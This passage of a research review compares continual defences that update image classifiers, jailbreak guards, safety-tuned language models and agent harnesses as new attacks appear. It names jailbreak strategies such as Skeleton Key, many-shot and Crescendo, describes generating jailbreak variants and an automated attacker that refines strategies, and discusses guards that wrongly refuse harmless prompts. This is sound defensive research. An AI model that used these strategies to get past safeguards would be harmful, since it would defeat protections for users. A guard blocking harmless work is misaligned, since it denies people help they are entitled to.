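During an update, the trainer does four things with each batch of newly attacked images.

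1. It trains the new model to give the correct labels, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. It adds random noise to the images and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases them. It trains the new model to give the same outputs as the old model on the results. This is isotropic pseudo replay.
3. It blends pairs of attacked images, giving each between 30% and 70% of the weight, and again trains the new model to match the old one. This is anisotropic pseudo replay.
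4. It penalises differences between the new model's outputs on an attacked image and on its noisy copy.

The noise is supposed to break up the new attack's pattern, so that matching the old model's outputs doesn't conflict with learning the new attack. The blends cover the gaps between classes, where neither the old nor the new attack supplies examples. The researchers first tried averaging the old model's outputs for the two images in a blend, but training sometimes collapsed, so they use the old model's output for the blend itself.

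These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after the last update. Joint training uses all the attacks together.

| Order | Method | PGD | FGSM | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, FGSM, PGD | Newest attack only | 44.04 | 40.70 | 70.93 |
| Unaltered, FGSM, PGD | Pseudo replay | 43.12 | 53.51 | 75.75 |
| PGD, FGSM, unaltered | Newest attack only | 21.87 | 36.80 | 84.59 |
| PGD, FGSM, unaltered | Pseudo replay | 42.35 | 52.44 | 76.66 |
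| Either | Joint training | 44.36 | 51.35 | 70.62 |

Pseudo replay came close to joint training, and sometimes beat it, without storing any old attacks. When PGD was the last attack in the order, pseudo replay scored about one point lower than joint training on PGD and almost 13 points higher on FGSM. With the same order on CIFAR-100, its final accuracy was 23.04% under PGD, 27.34% under FGSM and 47.08% on unaltered images.

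The most impressive gain, from 21.87% to 42.35% under PGD, comes from the order that trains on PGD first and on FGSM images and unaltered images later. Both of these later kinds of image lie inside the space that PGD searches, so a defender following CAR's definition would have had no reason to update after the first stage. Keeping the PGD-trained model would have avoided the forgetting.

In the experiment with two budgets, the attack space does change when the weak attack comes first. After training on the strong attack, pseudo replay kept 45.70% accuracy against the weak one, compared with 36.59% for training on the newest attack alone, but it was about two percentage points less accurate against the strong one. The size of the change is unclear because the paper gives the budgets as 8/255 and 80/255 and assigns the smaller to the strong attack, which is presumably a misprint.

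It is also unclear which model the test attacks were aimed at. *Defense without Forgetting* defines a fixed test set for each attack, which suggests that the attacked images were stored, whereas *Continual Adversarial Defense* describes its setting as white-box, meaning that the attacker can see inside the model. The results fit stored images better. In the first row of the table, a single FGSM step fools the final model more often than PGD's ten steps over the same space. After training on the newest attack alone, the attack with the weak budget did more damage than the one with the strong budget, although the strong budget allows every change that the weak one does.

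Neither result would be likely if the researchers had regenerated both attacks against the final model, so the accuracies against earlier attacks may be too high. The researchers also left out AutoAttack, on the grounds that people generally use it for evaluation rather than training, so they did not check the PGD figures with a stronger attack.

The method also relies on old attacks producing images similar to the noisy and blended ones. This is plausible when both attacks search the same ℓ∞ ball, but less so when the old attack is a warp and the new one is a pixel attack, because adding noise to the pixel attack doesn't move edges as a warp does. Wang and colleagues, who developed the routing method below, warn that this kind of replay may fail when attack types differ greatly.

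### Ten labelled examples per class

*Continual Adversarial Defense* starts from four principles. A defence should adapt to new attacks without forgetting old ones, learn from a few examples, use little memory, and stay accurate on clean and attacked images. The examples might come from web crawlers, a security team or the model's users.

The method keeps the original classifier, or target model, and adds a defence model for attacked images. The defender knows the formula for PGD attacks and trains the defence model on them before deployment. This training also makes room for later attacks by adding placeholder classes and drawing the features of each real class closer together. A small third network learns to distinguish clean images from attacked ones and sets the weight given to each model's answer.

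Each new attack then brings ten labelled examples per class, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. The update has four steps.

1. The defender discards examples that the defence model already classifies correctly.
2. The last layer gets a new output for every class, so that "dog under CW" is separate from "dog under PGD". With ten classes numbered from 0, class 5 under the third new attack becomes output 5 + 10 × 3 = 35. Dividing by 10 and taking the remainder recovers the class.
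3. The defender trains the new outputs for four epochs while keeping the feature-extracting layers fixed. Training uses both the new examples and stored summaries of earlier attacks.
4. The defender averages the new examples' features within each class, stores these averages, called prototypes, and can then delete the images.

After eight updates on CIFAR-10, the store holds 90 prototypes, one for each class under each of the nine attacks.

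On ImageNet-100, with nine ℓ∞ procedures, accuracy on the newest attack was between 81.9% and 83.5% after every update. Clean accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 89.8% for the target model alone. The results were steady partly because the attacks were similar. In a related test on CIFAR-10, a defence model trained only on PGD correctly classified 71% to 73% of images under four ℓ∞ procedures it had not been trained on. Updates on four other procedures raised this range to 76%–78%.

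The sequence with four attack types is more informative, but the paper gives only the average accuracy over all attacks so far. Multiplying each average by the number of attacks gives a total. With each new attack, this total rises by the accuracy on that attack minus any accuracy lost on earlier ones. For CW, the rise is 4 × 84.1 − 3 × 90.5, or about 65 points.

| Newest attack | Type | Average accuracy so far | Rise in total |
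|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ℓ∞ | 94.5 | |
| SNIM | ℓ∞ | 89.1 | 84 |
| VNIM | ℓ∞ | 90.5 | 93 |
| CW | ℓ2 | 84.1 | 65 |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 84.8 | 88 |
| EAD | ℓ1 | 81.1 | 63 |
| EADEN | ℓ1 | 82.1 | 88 |
| OnePixel | ℓ0 | 82.8 | 88 |
| SparseFool | ℓ0 | 78.2 | 41 |

The first ℓ2 attack and the first ℓ1 attack did a lot of damage, while the next attack of the same type did little, as expected from the distinction between spaces and procedures. The ℓ0 attacks showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because OnePixel is mild. Even the undefended target model classified 39.1% of the OnePixel images correctly.

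A shorter experiment, which used one attack of each type (PGD, CW, EAD and OnePixel), also weakens the case. The same calculation gives rises of 85, 80 and 81 points, and CW did far less damage than in the longer sequence. The distinction seems to matter, but these experiments can't show how much.

In the shorter experiment, the full method's final average was 85.3%. Removing the prototypes lowered this to 78.5%, and removing the reserved room lowered it to 71.8%. Limited examples and memory also reduce the average. In the longer sequence, a version with unlimited examples and memory, which trains a separate defence model for every attack, averaged 95.2% after the eight updates, 17 points more than the ordinary method.

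The researchers suggest that a defence might eventually encounter enough attacks to need no more updates. After 30 updates on simulated attacks, accuracy on four unseen procedures levelled off at 88.7%. But all four were ℓ∞ attacks, so this is evidence only about new procedures within that space. When new types of attack kept being added, average accuracy fell from 94.5% to 78.2%.

None of these figures is a robust accuracy in the sense that CAR requires, because the attacker computes every attack against the target model alone. The attacker knows that model's design and training data but not the defence, and the attack images stay the same when the defender updates the defence.

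An attacker who knew about the defence could try to fool the small network that separates clean images from altered ones. Removing that network lowered clean accuracy from 95.8% to 55.9% but left the average accuracies on attacked images unchanged to three decimal places, so the network must send nearly all attacked images to the defence model. An altered image that passed as clean would go to the target model, which classified almost nothing correctly under the ℓ∞ attacks. The published accuracies measure how well the system handles images designed to fool an undefended model, and they could be much lower for attacks designed against the whole system.

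### A router for every attack

In Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing, routers select and combine defence experts for each input. Wang and colleagues build the method on CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, and keep CLIP's weights fixed. The experts are small sets of extra weights that all attacks share, but each attack has its own single-layer router. A separate network, the sentinel, selects the router for each image.

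When a new attack appears, the defender

1. generates attacked versions of the full training set;
2. adds a router, then trains it and the experts for 30 epochs;
3. averages the weights of the experts that had been most active on earlier attacks, half and half, with copies saved before the update;
4. stores the mean and covariance of the attacked images' features;
5. trains the sentinel for 20 epochs on features from the new attack and artificial features for the old ones.

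The stored statistics replace the old images. The mean records the typical features under an attack, and the covariance records how they vary together. To produce an artificial example, the trainer draws a random vector z and computes μ + Lz, where μ is the mean and L is a matrix for which LLᵀ equals the covariance. The sentinel can then compare these examples with the new attack. It learns a text-like description of every attack and, when the system is in use, picks the router whose description best matches the image.

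The main results are for ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows percentage accuracy at the end of each sequence. The last column gives the best competing method's accuracy on the newest attack.

| Sequence | Newest attack | Earlier attacks | Clean | Best rival, newest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack, DeepFool | 69.79 | 67.38–68.56 | 70.34 | 59.07 |
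| FGSM, BIM, PGD, Square, BruSLe, MCG, DIM | 64.14 | 60.71–63.07 | 75.92 | 55.93 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | 38.21 | 42.75–58.33 | 76.84 | 36.94 |
| PGD, from strong to weak | 55.78 | 24.12–51.03 | 62.30 | 52.31 |

The results in the first two rows look too good. DeepFool keeps changing an image until the model's answer changes, and the paper lists a limit of 50 steps but no limit on the size of the change. A successful run against the final model should fool it on nearly every image, but accuracy under DeepFool is only about half a point below clean accuracy.

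Other results in these sequences also don't follow the expected order. AutoAttack did less damage than PGD at the same budget, although AutoAttack searches more thoroughly. In the longer sequence, one-step FGSM did more damage than 20-step PGD, and DIM, with twice PGD's budget, did the least damage of any attack.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers made the test images once, against another model. The paper describes generating test data with each attack but doesn't mention regenerating it after updates. Another possibility is that the routing disrupts the gradients that the attacks follow, which would make them fail without making the model robust. In either case, an attacker who knew the updated system could probably do much better. The paper doesn't test an attacker who alters an image so that the sentinel picks the wrong router.

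In the last row's sequence, more search steps and bigger budgets reduce accuracy, as they should. The method leads the best rival by 1.4 to 3.5 points there, compared with about 5 to 12 points in the first two sequences. The routing may well help, but the smaller lead is the better estimate of how much.

Only the ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 sequence is built around new attack types, and accuracy on the two later types is far lower. Even these figures may be too high, because the attack searches ran for only five steps for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and 15 for ℓ1.

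This sequence also has the only union accuracy reported in any of the three papers' main results, 38.21%. For all seven methods compared, the union accuracy equals the ℓ1 accuracy to two decimal places. A true union accuracy would match only if every image classified correctly under the ℓ1 attack were also classified correctly under the other two. The researchers more likely reported the lowest of the three accuracies, in which case the true union accuracy is probably lower.

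The method needs little memory of earlier attacks. When the researchers removed the stored statistics but kept the separate routers, accuracy after the first sequence fell by two to five points. The system trains about 58,000 parameters, while competing methods each train more than 80 million. But it needs a lot of data on the new attack. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, a later paper by the same developers and two colleagues, studies updates from only a few examples.

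### Measuring these methods against CAR

The three papers don't use CAR's definition, and their main experiments measure its bounds unevenly.

| Bound | Pseudo replay | Continual Adversarial Defense | Defense routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ_known | Each attack separately | Newest attack, or an average | Each attack, and one doubtful union |
| δ_unknown | Not measured | New ℓ∞ procedures only | Five other kinds of image change, separately |
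| Δt | Not measured | Number of examples and epochs | Memory and computation, but no hours |
| δ_c | Measured | Measured | Measured |

The bound on clean error, δ_c, is the easiest to check because it doesn't depend on how well the attacker searched. On CIFAR-10, Continual Adversarial Defense had a clean error of about 0.04, while pseudo replay ended at about 0.24. The invented company in the earlier example set δ_c at 0.10, so it could use only Continual Adversarial Defense.

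The routing paper has the most useful results for δ_unknown. After the sequence that ended with DeepFool, Wang and colleagues tested the system on fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warps and JPEG distortion, none of which it had trained on. Accuracy ranged from 47.49% for fog to 60.45% for elastic warps. Taken at face value, δ_unknown would have to be at least 0.53 to cover fog alone, and higher if an attacker could choose among the five. The researchers didn't then train the system on these changes, so the experiment measures error on new attacks but not recovery from them.

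The largest omission is the recovery window, Δt. Dai and colleagues had warned in 2024 that measuring accuracy before and after each attack in a fixed sequence leaves out the time an update takes. A defender with few examples would spend most of that time collecting them. Training for four epochs on 100 images is quick, but the defender first needs ten labelled examples of every class. If a company identifies 20 attacked images a day, spread evenly over ten classes, it has enough after five days. But if one class supplies only one image a day, collection takes ten days, and a seven-day recovery window would close before training begins.

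## Experiments on language models that meet new jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers often learn about a new jailbreak from a few logged conversations or a forum post, after it has already worked for some users. This is closer to adversarial resilience, in which the defender sees attacks but not the formula behind them, than to CAR. None of the experiments below sets CAR's bounds, but most of CAR's terms have counterparts for language models.

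### What the terms become

| Term for image classifiers | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Original input | A harmful request that the model ought to refuse |
| Attack type | A jailbreak strategy, such as role-play or putting the request into code |
| Attack space | Every prompt that uses the strategy, with no formula to mark its limits |
| Robust error | Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer |
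| Union error | The share of harmful requests for which at least one known strategy works |
| Clean error | Wrongful refusals, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses |

Role-play attacks have no defined boundary like that of an ℓ2 ball, which a tester can search for the worst change. Nobody can list every story an attacker might tell, or say when a rewording becomes a new strategy. Testers therefore count successes over the prompts they have generated, which, apart from scoring mistakes, can only underestimate robust error. The count also depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at the same request succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

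Wrongful refusals need a separate bound. For images, clean error can't exceed robust error when the attack space contains the unaltered image. But harmless requests lie outside the attack space of harmful ones, so limiting the attack success rate doesn't limit wrongful refusals. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and would meet the 2025 definition of CAR at any δ_known. Only the 2024 game excludes such a system, because it has a separate bound, δ_c.

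### One example of each strategy

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class each one belongs to, instead of looking for one defence that resists every attack. The paper points out that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. Its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well a defence works after it is given a few successful examples of a jailbreak strategy.

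Peng and colleagues defend a system in which a guard classifier, a separate model, blocks the prompts it judges harmful and a target model answers the rest. The guard was Llama-Guard-2-8B, and the targets were GPT-4o and two smaller models from the Llama and Mistral families. They assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer only after it has reached the user.

The benchmark has six strategies, each with a variant that the defence never sees during the update.

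| Strategy | General idea | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until it works | Adds misspellings and translated words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside another task | Uses a different task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds another instruction |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
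| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

The researchers ran every strategy on 100 harmful requests to produce the examples a defence could learn from. They used 100 different requests to test the same strategies and another 100 to test the variants, so a defence could not succeed by memorising topics.

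### Multiplying the examples

A defender can generate as many examples of an image attack as needed from its formula, but a single jailbreak is very little to train on. Peng and colleagues therefore used a language model to generate more examples. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model first summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new prompt applying it to the new request. They call this jailbreak proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. Some attempts failed, including one that was meant to copy Skeleton Key with a dangerous request but in effect asked how to build a signal to warn neighbours of an emergency.

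They then compared five ways of using the observed and generated prompts.

- **Guard fine-tuning** trains the guard classifier further on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Regex** has a language model write text-matching patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that fits one.
- **Embedding** converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fits a simple classifier to those numbers.
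- **Guard few-shot** leaves the guard's weights alone but shows it the five most similar known jailbreaks with each new prompt.
- **Defence prompt** has a language model write a short reminder about safety, which the system adds to prompts that resemble a known jailbreak.

With one example per strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the variants. If half of all attacks had succeeded before, 0.2% and 3.2% would succeed afterwards. Regex cut the success rate on the original strategies more than 15-fold, but it lost far more of its benefit on the variants than guard fine-tuning did, as expected of a method that matches surface text. Success rates generally fell further when the defence saw more examples, up to 25 per strategy, though some methods improved faster than others.

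Fine-tuning did best because it gained the most from the generated prompts. Over the original strategies and variants combined, attack success fell from 12% when the guard trained only on the observed jailbreaks to about 1.3% when it also had 1,000 generated attempts per strategy. The researchers repeated the observed jailbreaks to keep the two training sets the same size, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. Adding the generated attempts only halved attack success for the regex and embedding methods. The defence prompt started ahead of fine-tuning but hardly improved. Fine-tuning probably gained more because it can change which features of a prompt the guard detects, while the embedding method uses fixed ones.

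Using a more capable model to write the new prompts mattered less. The generators ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Attack success under guard fine-tuning was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily as the generators became more capable.

All five methods increased refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user queries filtered to remove inappropriate content. Guard fine-tuning increased them only minimally. However, the researchers had reset the guard's blocking threshold after training to keep refusals at their previous level, and the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. They acknowledge that the result may be good partly because the guard had adapted to that dataset.

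The benchmark tests recovery but not forgetting, because each defence learns all the strategies at once. It also leaves out the time an update takes. The 1.3% is an average over strategies, so an attacker who could try all six on the same request would succeed more often. The method can't start until at least one attack has succeeded, which is too late if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues consider it most suitable when a single failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs long access to a jailbroken model to do harm.

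### A guard that looks for unfamiliar prompts

The developer still has to find that first example. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the search in *AdaptiveGuard*, using a guard classifier that flags prompts unlike any it trained on. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. Their guard is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they trained it on about 19,000 safe and unsafe prompts in plain English.

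For each new prompt x, the system computes how far x lies from typical safe and typical unsafe prompts and keeps the smaller distance:

d(x) = min over c of √( (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) )

Here f(x) is the guard's internal features for the prompt, c is either "safe" or "unsafe", and μ_c is the average of the features for that class. Σ is the covariance of the features, and dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary prompts vary little. The system flags a prompt if its distance is greater than that of 99% of the training prompts.

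In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks from ten strategies and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the flagged prompts were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. Jailbreaks made up more than half of the test but would be much rarer in normal use. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 96 jailbreaks and 3,500 ordinary prompts out of every 100,000 prompts. Somebody would have to separate the two before training the guard to block the jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues trained only on real jailbreaks, so their results assume perfect sorting.

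Training was fast. For each jailbreak strategy, the researchers started from the same guard and gave it about 50 jailbreaks one at a time, updating it after each. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. After every update, they tested the guard on 50 other jailbreaks from the same strategy. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates and a maximum of 38. Each update took 0.60 seconds, so 38 would take about 23 seconds. Llama Guard, the commercial-scale alternative, needed a median of four updates under the same procedure.

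Attacks built from a fixed template took the fewest updates, since such prompts share most of their wording. Requests in Base64, a standard text encoding, and requests translated into Zulu took longer and sometimes levelled off at a lower detection rate. Final detection ranged from 90% to 100% across the ten strategies. The true rates may be lower, because the test included only jailbreaks that the detector had already flagged and left out those that got past it by looking most like ordinary text.

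### What the retention scores leave open

Yang and colleagues measured retention by testing the updated guard on the 954 ordinary prompts, 314 safe and 640 unsafe. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts the guard blocks with the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe. The score barely changed during the updates and ended at 85%.

A steady F1 score suggests that the guard has forgotten little, but it doesn't show how often the guard wrongly refuses safe prompts. If F1 is calculated in the usual way, with "unsafe" as the class to detect, a guard that blocked all 954 prompts would score 80.3%. A score of 85.2% could mean that the guard misses about a quarter of the unsafe prompts and wrongly refuses no safe ones, or that it catches every unsafe prompt and wrongly refuses 71% of the safe ones. When the researchers updated all the guard's weights instead of the small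 LoRA set, detection was 100% for every strategy and the F1 score fell to 80%, so the guard may have learned to block nearly everything.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained one guard on all ten strategies in turn, without resetting it in between. It blocked 100% of the test jailbreaks for every strategy, and 98% on average when training on each strategy was stopped early. The researchers conclude that the guard remembers earlier attacks, but they appear to have tested it on each strategy only right after training on it. If so, the 100% for the first strategy was measured before the other nine updates, and the experiment shows how well the guard can keep learning. Measuring retention would require testing the final guard on all ten strategies.

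### Adding entries to a knowledge base

A system that stores attacks instead of training on them is less likely to forget them. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) keeps three collections of text: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of jailbreak strategies, and harmful answers that jailbreaks have produced. A language model compares each incoming prompt with the first two collections and each outgoing answer with the third. If the check on answers catches an attack that the check on prompts missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection. It also searches the web periodically for new jailbreak datasets and papers.

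With the collections already filled, the system detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, while the best competing guard detected 72.0%. The researchers chose target models with weak built-in protection to make the guard's effect easier to see. Because the system looks up similar examples, it works best when attackers reuse text. It detected 100% of jailbreaks that used two widely shared role-play templates, but only 70% to 77% of those from PAIR, which writes a new prompt for each request.

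To test adaptation, the researchers started without the initial collections. After an average of 90 adversarial prompts, feedback had raised detection from 3.3% to 80.0%. Guard fine-tuning needed far fewer examples in *Rapid Response*, though the two experiments used different attacks and scoring. The system cannot learn from an attack that gets past both checks, because that attack never enters the collection. If the system mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, it would add a harmless prompt to the collection and could then block similar prompts.

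The filled system had an F1 score of 0.958 on a mixture of over 1,400 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Together with the detection rate, this implies that it blocked roughly 2% of the harmless prompts. This rate is low, but it applies to the system before feedback has added anything.

### Training the model against an attacker that keeps searching

Guards leave the language model itself unchanged, but Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrain it in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. They use a second language model to search for new jailbreaks instead of waiting for users to discover them. This attacker starts with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from ten research papers, then works through about 4,000 harmful requests. When an attempt fails, it analyses the failure and proposes a revised or new strategy. The researchers fine-tune the attacker on its successes, then train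 the defending model to refuse the prompts that worked.

The experiment ran for two rounds, starting from a model that its developers had already hardened against jailbreaks. The table shows the share of 100 new harmful requests on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| Stage | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Round 1, before the attacker trains | 55% |
| Round 1, after the attacker trains | 73% |
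| Round 1, after the defender trains | 4% |
| Round 2, after the attacker trains | 9% |
| Round 2, after the defender trains | 7% |

Because this score counts the best of eight attempts, it is closer to robust error than a simple average would be. The first repair was a large improvement. The second changed the result on a net two requests out of 100, which could easily be chance. Fictional scenarios and role-play were the attacker's most common kind of successful strategy in the first round but made up less than 5% in the second, when technical language and indirect questions became the most common.

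To limit forgetting, each round trains the original model again instead of the latest one, so only the stored attacks carry over from earlier rounds. This seems to have worked over two rounds, after which six published attacks all had success rates of zero. The original model already resisted most of these attacks, but it failed on 68.5% of requests hidden inside coding tasks.

The Simple Adaptive Attack, which came from outside the loop and was not among the ten papers, succeeded on 100% of requests against the original model, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. So after the first round the defender was still almost defenceless against this attack, even though it resisted nearly all attempts by the attacker in its own loop. The Simple Adaptive Attack's success rates come from a rule-based scorer. A language model acting as judge had counted most of the original model's answers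 to the same attack as safe, so the measured rate depends heavily on how harmfulness is judged.

Average scores on eleven tests of general ability stayed at about 56%, but some individual scores changed considerably. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, while one of the two coding scores rose from 28.7% to 42.7%. None of these tests measures wrongful refusals.

### A short learned prefix

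Retraining a model and sending it to every customer is slow, and some customers run their own copies. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) keep the model's weights unchanged and train a prefix of 50 vectors that the system places before every input. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

Training requires a second model that already behaves more safely. The first stage trains the prefix to make the original model reproduce the safer model's answers. The second raises the probability of the safer model's answers relative to the original's. Both stages together took 1.70 hours for a prefix that reduces toxic language, compared with 2.00 to 2.32 hours for LoRA. Models with a prefix trained to refuse harmful requests had attack success rates comparable to those of the safer models they imitated.

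The method suits a vendor who has fixed a problem in one model and wants to transfer the fix to other models. It's less suited to a newly discovered jailbreak, unless an available model already resists it.

The researchers also tested two repairs in sequence, though neither concerned jailbreaks. They trained a prefix to reduce toxicity, then trained it further to reduce gender bias. They defined the toxic rate as the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer out of 25.

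| Prefix on Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Toxicity only | 43% |
| Toxicity, then bias | 58% |
| Toxicity, then bias, with replay | 58% |
| Second prefix for bias added to the first, with replay | 83% |
| Average of two separate prefixes | 100% |

The second repair removed about a quarter of the first repair's benefit. Replaying toxicity examples didn't help, although replay had prevented much of the forgetting in the image experiments. A prefix of 50 vectors may be too small for both tasks. The size of the loss is uncertain. In the main toxicity experiment, a prefix on the same model had a toxic rate of 12.5%, compared with 43% here, with the same number of answers per prompt. If two versions of the same repair can differ by 30 points, a difference of 15 points is weak evidence of forgetting.

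### Rewriting the software around an agent

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or editing files. The harness is the program around the model that tracks its work and carries out its tool calls, so it can block a dangerous action even if the model attempts it. In *HASTE*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) use language models to rewrite the harness when a new attack appears.

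The process starts from either a research paper that describes the attack or a few observed cases. One model summarises how the attack works. A second writes safety requirements, a third generates new attacks along with tasks the agent should be able to complete safely, and a fourth revises the harness. A judge then runs the cases and reports the failures, and the cycle repeats five times. The model that revises the harness has no access to the generated cases, so it can't write rules that fit only those.

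On Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky tasks for agents, average attack success across four language models was 51.4% without a defence, 35.8% when HASTE had only a written description, and 28.5% when it also had examples. The last figure is just low enough for the invented company with a δ_known of 0.30. As in *Rapid Response*, generating new attacks was essential. In a test on one model, reusing the first round's cases left attack success at 53.7%, almost the same as with no defence, while generating new ones reduced it to 26.0%.

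The quality of the repair varied greatly between runs. On a second benchmark, STAC, which chains harmless-looking tool calls into a harmful sequence, attacks on the same model succeeded 39.1% of the time on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 27.1 percentage points. A developer facing a real attack would get the result of only one run, so they would need to test the new harness before trusting it.

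Xiong and colleagues also tested retention directly by introducing eight types of risk one after another, adapting the harness to each, and retesting the first type after every stage. Attack success on the first type generally rose as they added the others, both for HASTE, with or without observed examples, and for Meta-Harness, a rival method that learns from a fixed set of cases. HASTE with examples had the lowest attack success at most stages.

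No model weights changed during this experiment, so the weight drift that explains forgetting in image classifiers can't be the cause. It seems that a language model editing a program can weaken an old rule while adding a new one, as a human programmer can. Programmers guard against this by rerunning old tests after every change. Each stage of the experiment adapted the harness only to the newest risk. Including cases from earlier risks would be equivalent to replay.

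### Close variants and harmless look-alikes

A repair can fail by being too narrow or too broad. Suppose attackers discover that a model will answer harmful requests presented as scenes in a screenplay. A developer who has trained a guard on a few such examples would want to know how it handles four groups of prompts.

| Prompt | Correct response | What a mistake would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A new harmful request as a screenplay | Block | The repair failed |
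| A harmful request as a radio play | Block | The repair is too narrow |
| A writer's harmless screenplay | Answer | The repair is too broad |
| An ordinary question | Answer | The guard has become worse in general |

The harmless screenplay is the easiest case to overlook. If 50 of every 10,000 queries involve genuine screenplays, a guard that blocks all of them raises the overall rate of wrongful refusals by only half a percentage point. The increase would barely show in a test on ordinary queries, like the one with WildChat, even though no screenwriter could get help with a screenplay.

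Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence on close variants. Guard fine-tuning reduced attack success more than 240-fold on the original strategies but only about 15-fold on the variants, so most of the attacks that still worked were presumably variants. The variants came from the researchers' own list, and attackers who can see what the guard blocks may find better ones.

There is less evidence on harmless prompts that look harmful. Chang and colleagues included 100 harmless role-play prompts among their 1,000 harmless ones. GuardrailAgent's scores imply that it blocked about 16 of the 1,000, and so at most about 16% of the role-play prompts. HASTE invents tasks that can be completed safely while it is repairing the harness. Its score for safely completing such tasks rose from 44.5% to 58.4% when it had examples, so blanket refusal is unlikely to explain its lower attack success. Wang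 and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that overcautious models tend to refuse, as training data, so it can't also serve as an independent test.

### How the repairs compare

The table compares the main experiments, and "not measured" refers to those alone.

| Study | What changes | Examples needed | Time or steps | Earlier defences after later updates | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
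| Peng and colleagues | Guard classifier | 1 to 25 per strategy, plus generated prompts | One pass through the training data, time not measured | Not measured | Minimal rise on ordinary queries |
| Yang and colleagues | Guard classifier | Median of 2, at most 38 | 0.60 seconds per example | Apparently not measured for earlier jailbreaks | Not measured separately |
| Chang and colleagues | Knowledge base | About 90 to reach 80% detection | One new entry per attack caught late | Old entries remain, effect on detection unclear | Roughly 2% before feedback |
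| Wang and colleagues | The model | Successful attacks from a pool of 4,000 requests | Two rounds, time not measured | No success for six published attacks after round 2 | Not measured |
| Arif and colleagues | Learned prefix | About 1,000 prompts and a safer model | 1.70 hours | Toxic rate rose from 43% to 58% | Not measured |
| Xiong and colleagues | Agent's harness | A description, or a few cases | Five rounds, time not measured | Attack success on the first risk generally rose | Only as part of a combined score |

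As with the image classifiers, training would probably take up less of a seven-day recovery window than the work that comes before it.

Filling the gaps in the retention column would take little time for a guard classifier. AdaptiveGuard classifies a prompt in 0.01 seconds, so a developer could test each new version on 10,000 stored jailbreaks in under two minutes. The same check would take about three hours with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which needs 1.10 seconds per prompt on the same researchers' hardware. Either check would fit easily within the window, and running it before every release would show whether the latest repair had made the guard vulnerable again to earlier jailbreaks.

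## Experiments in which the attacker responds to the update

Several of the repairs described so far were tested only against attacks that researchers had prepared in advance, but a real attacker can study the repaired model. Suppose the company with the spatial warp tests its repair on warped images that fooled the old model and finds an error of 0.24. An attacker who searches for new warps against the repaired model might raise the error to 0.40. The company would then be above its strict bound of 0.30 without knowing it, and no recovery window would open because the attack type is not new.

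If the defence learns from inputs it receives during use, an attacker can also send inputs that corrupt the update before it is finished. This requires the ability to influence the training data, whereas adapting an attack to the updated model requires only some access to that model, so the two need separate experiments.

### Malware detectors and a growing set of tools

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies adaptation in programs that detect malicious Android apps. Someone disguising malware can't change it freely, because the app still has to run and do its harm. The attackers therefore transplant fragments of code from harmless apps into the malicious one. The main hardening experiments use 3,143 fragments, which together define the attack space.

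REPLICANT is an attack program that learns by trial and error which fragment to add next. In the version used for hardening, it receives the detector's confidence score after every addition and is rewarded for lowering it. An older attack, APG, adds the fragments that contribute most to a "harmless" verdict.

The researchers hardened seven detectors by adversarial training with each attack. In each of 15 rounds, they attacked the current detector, added the successful disguises to its training data and retrained it. Then they ran both attacks with full access to the hardened detectors. The table shows average attack success.

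| Attack used in training | REPLICANT attacks | APG attacks |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
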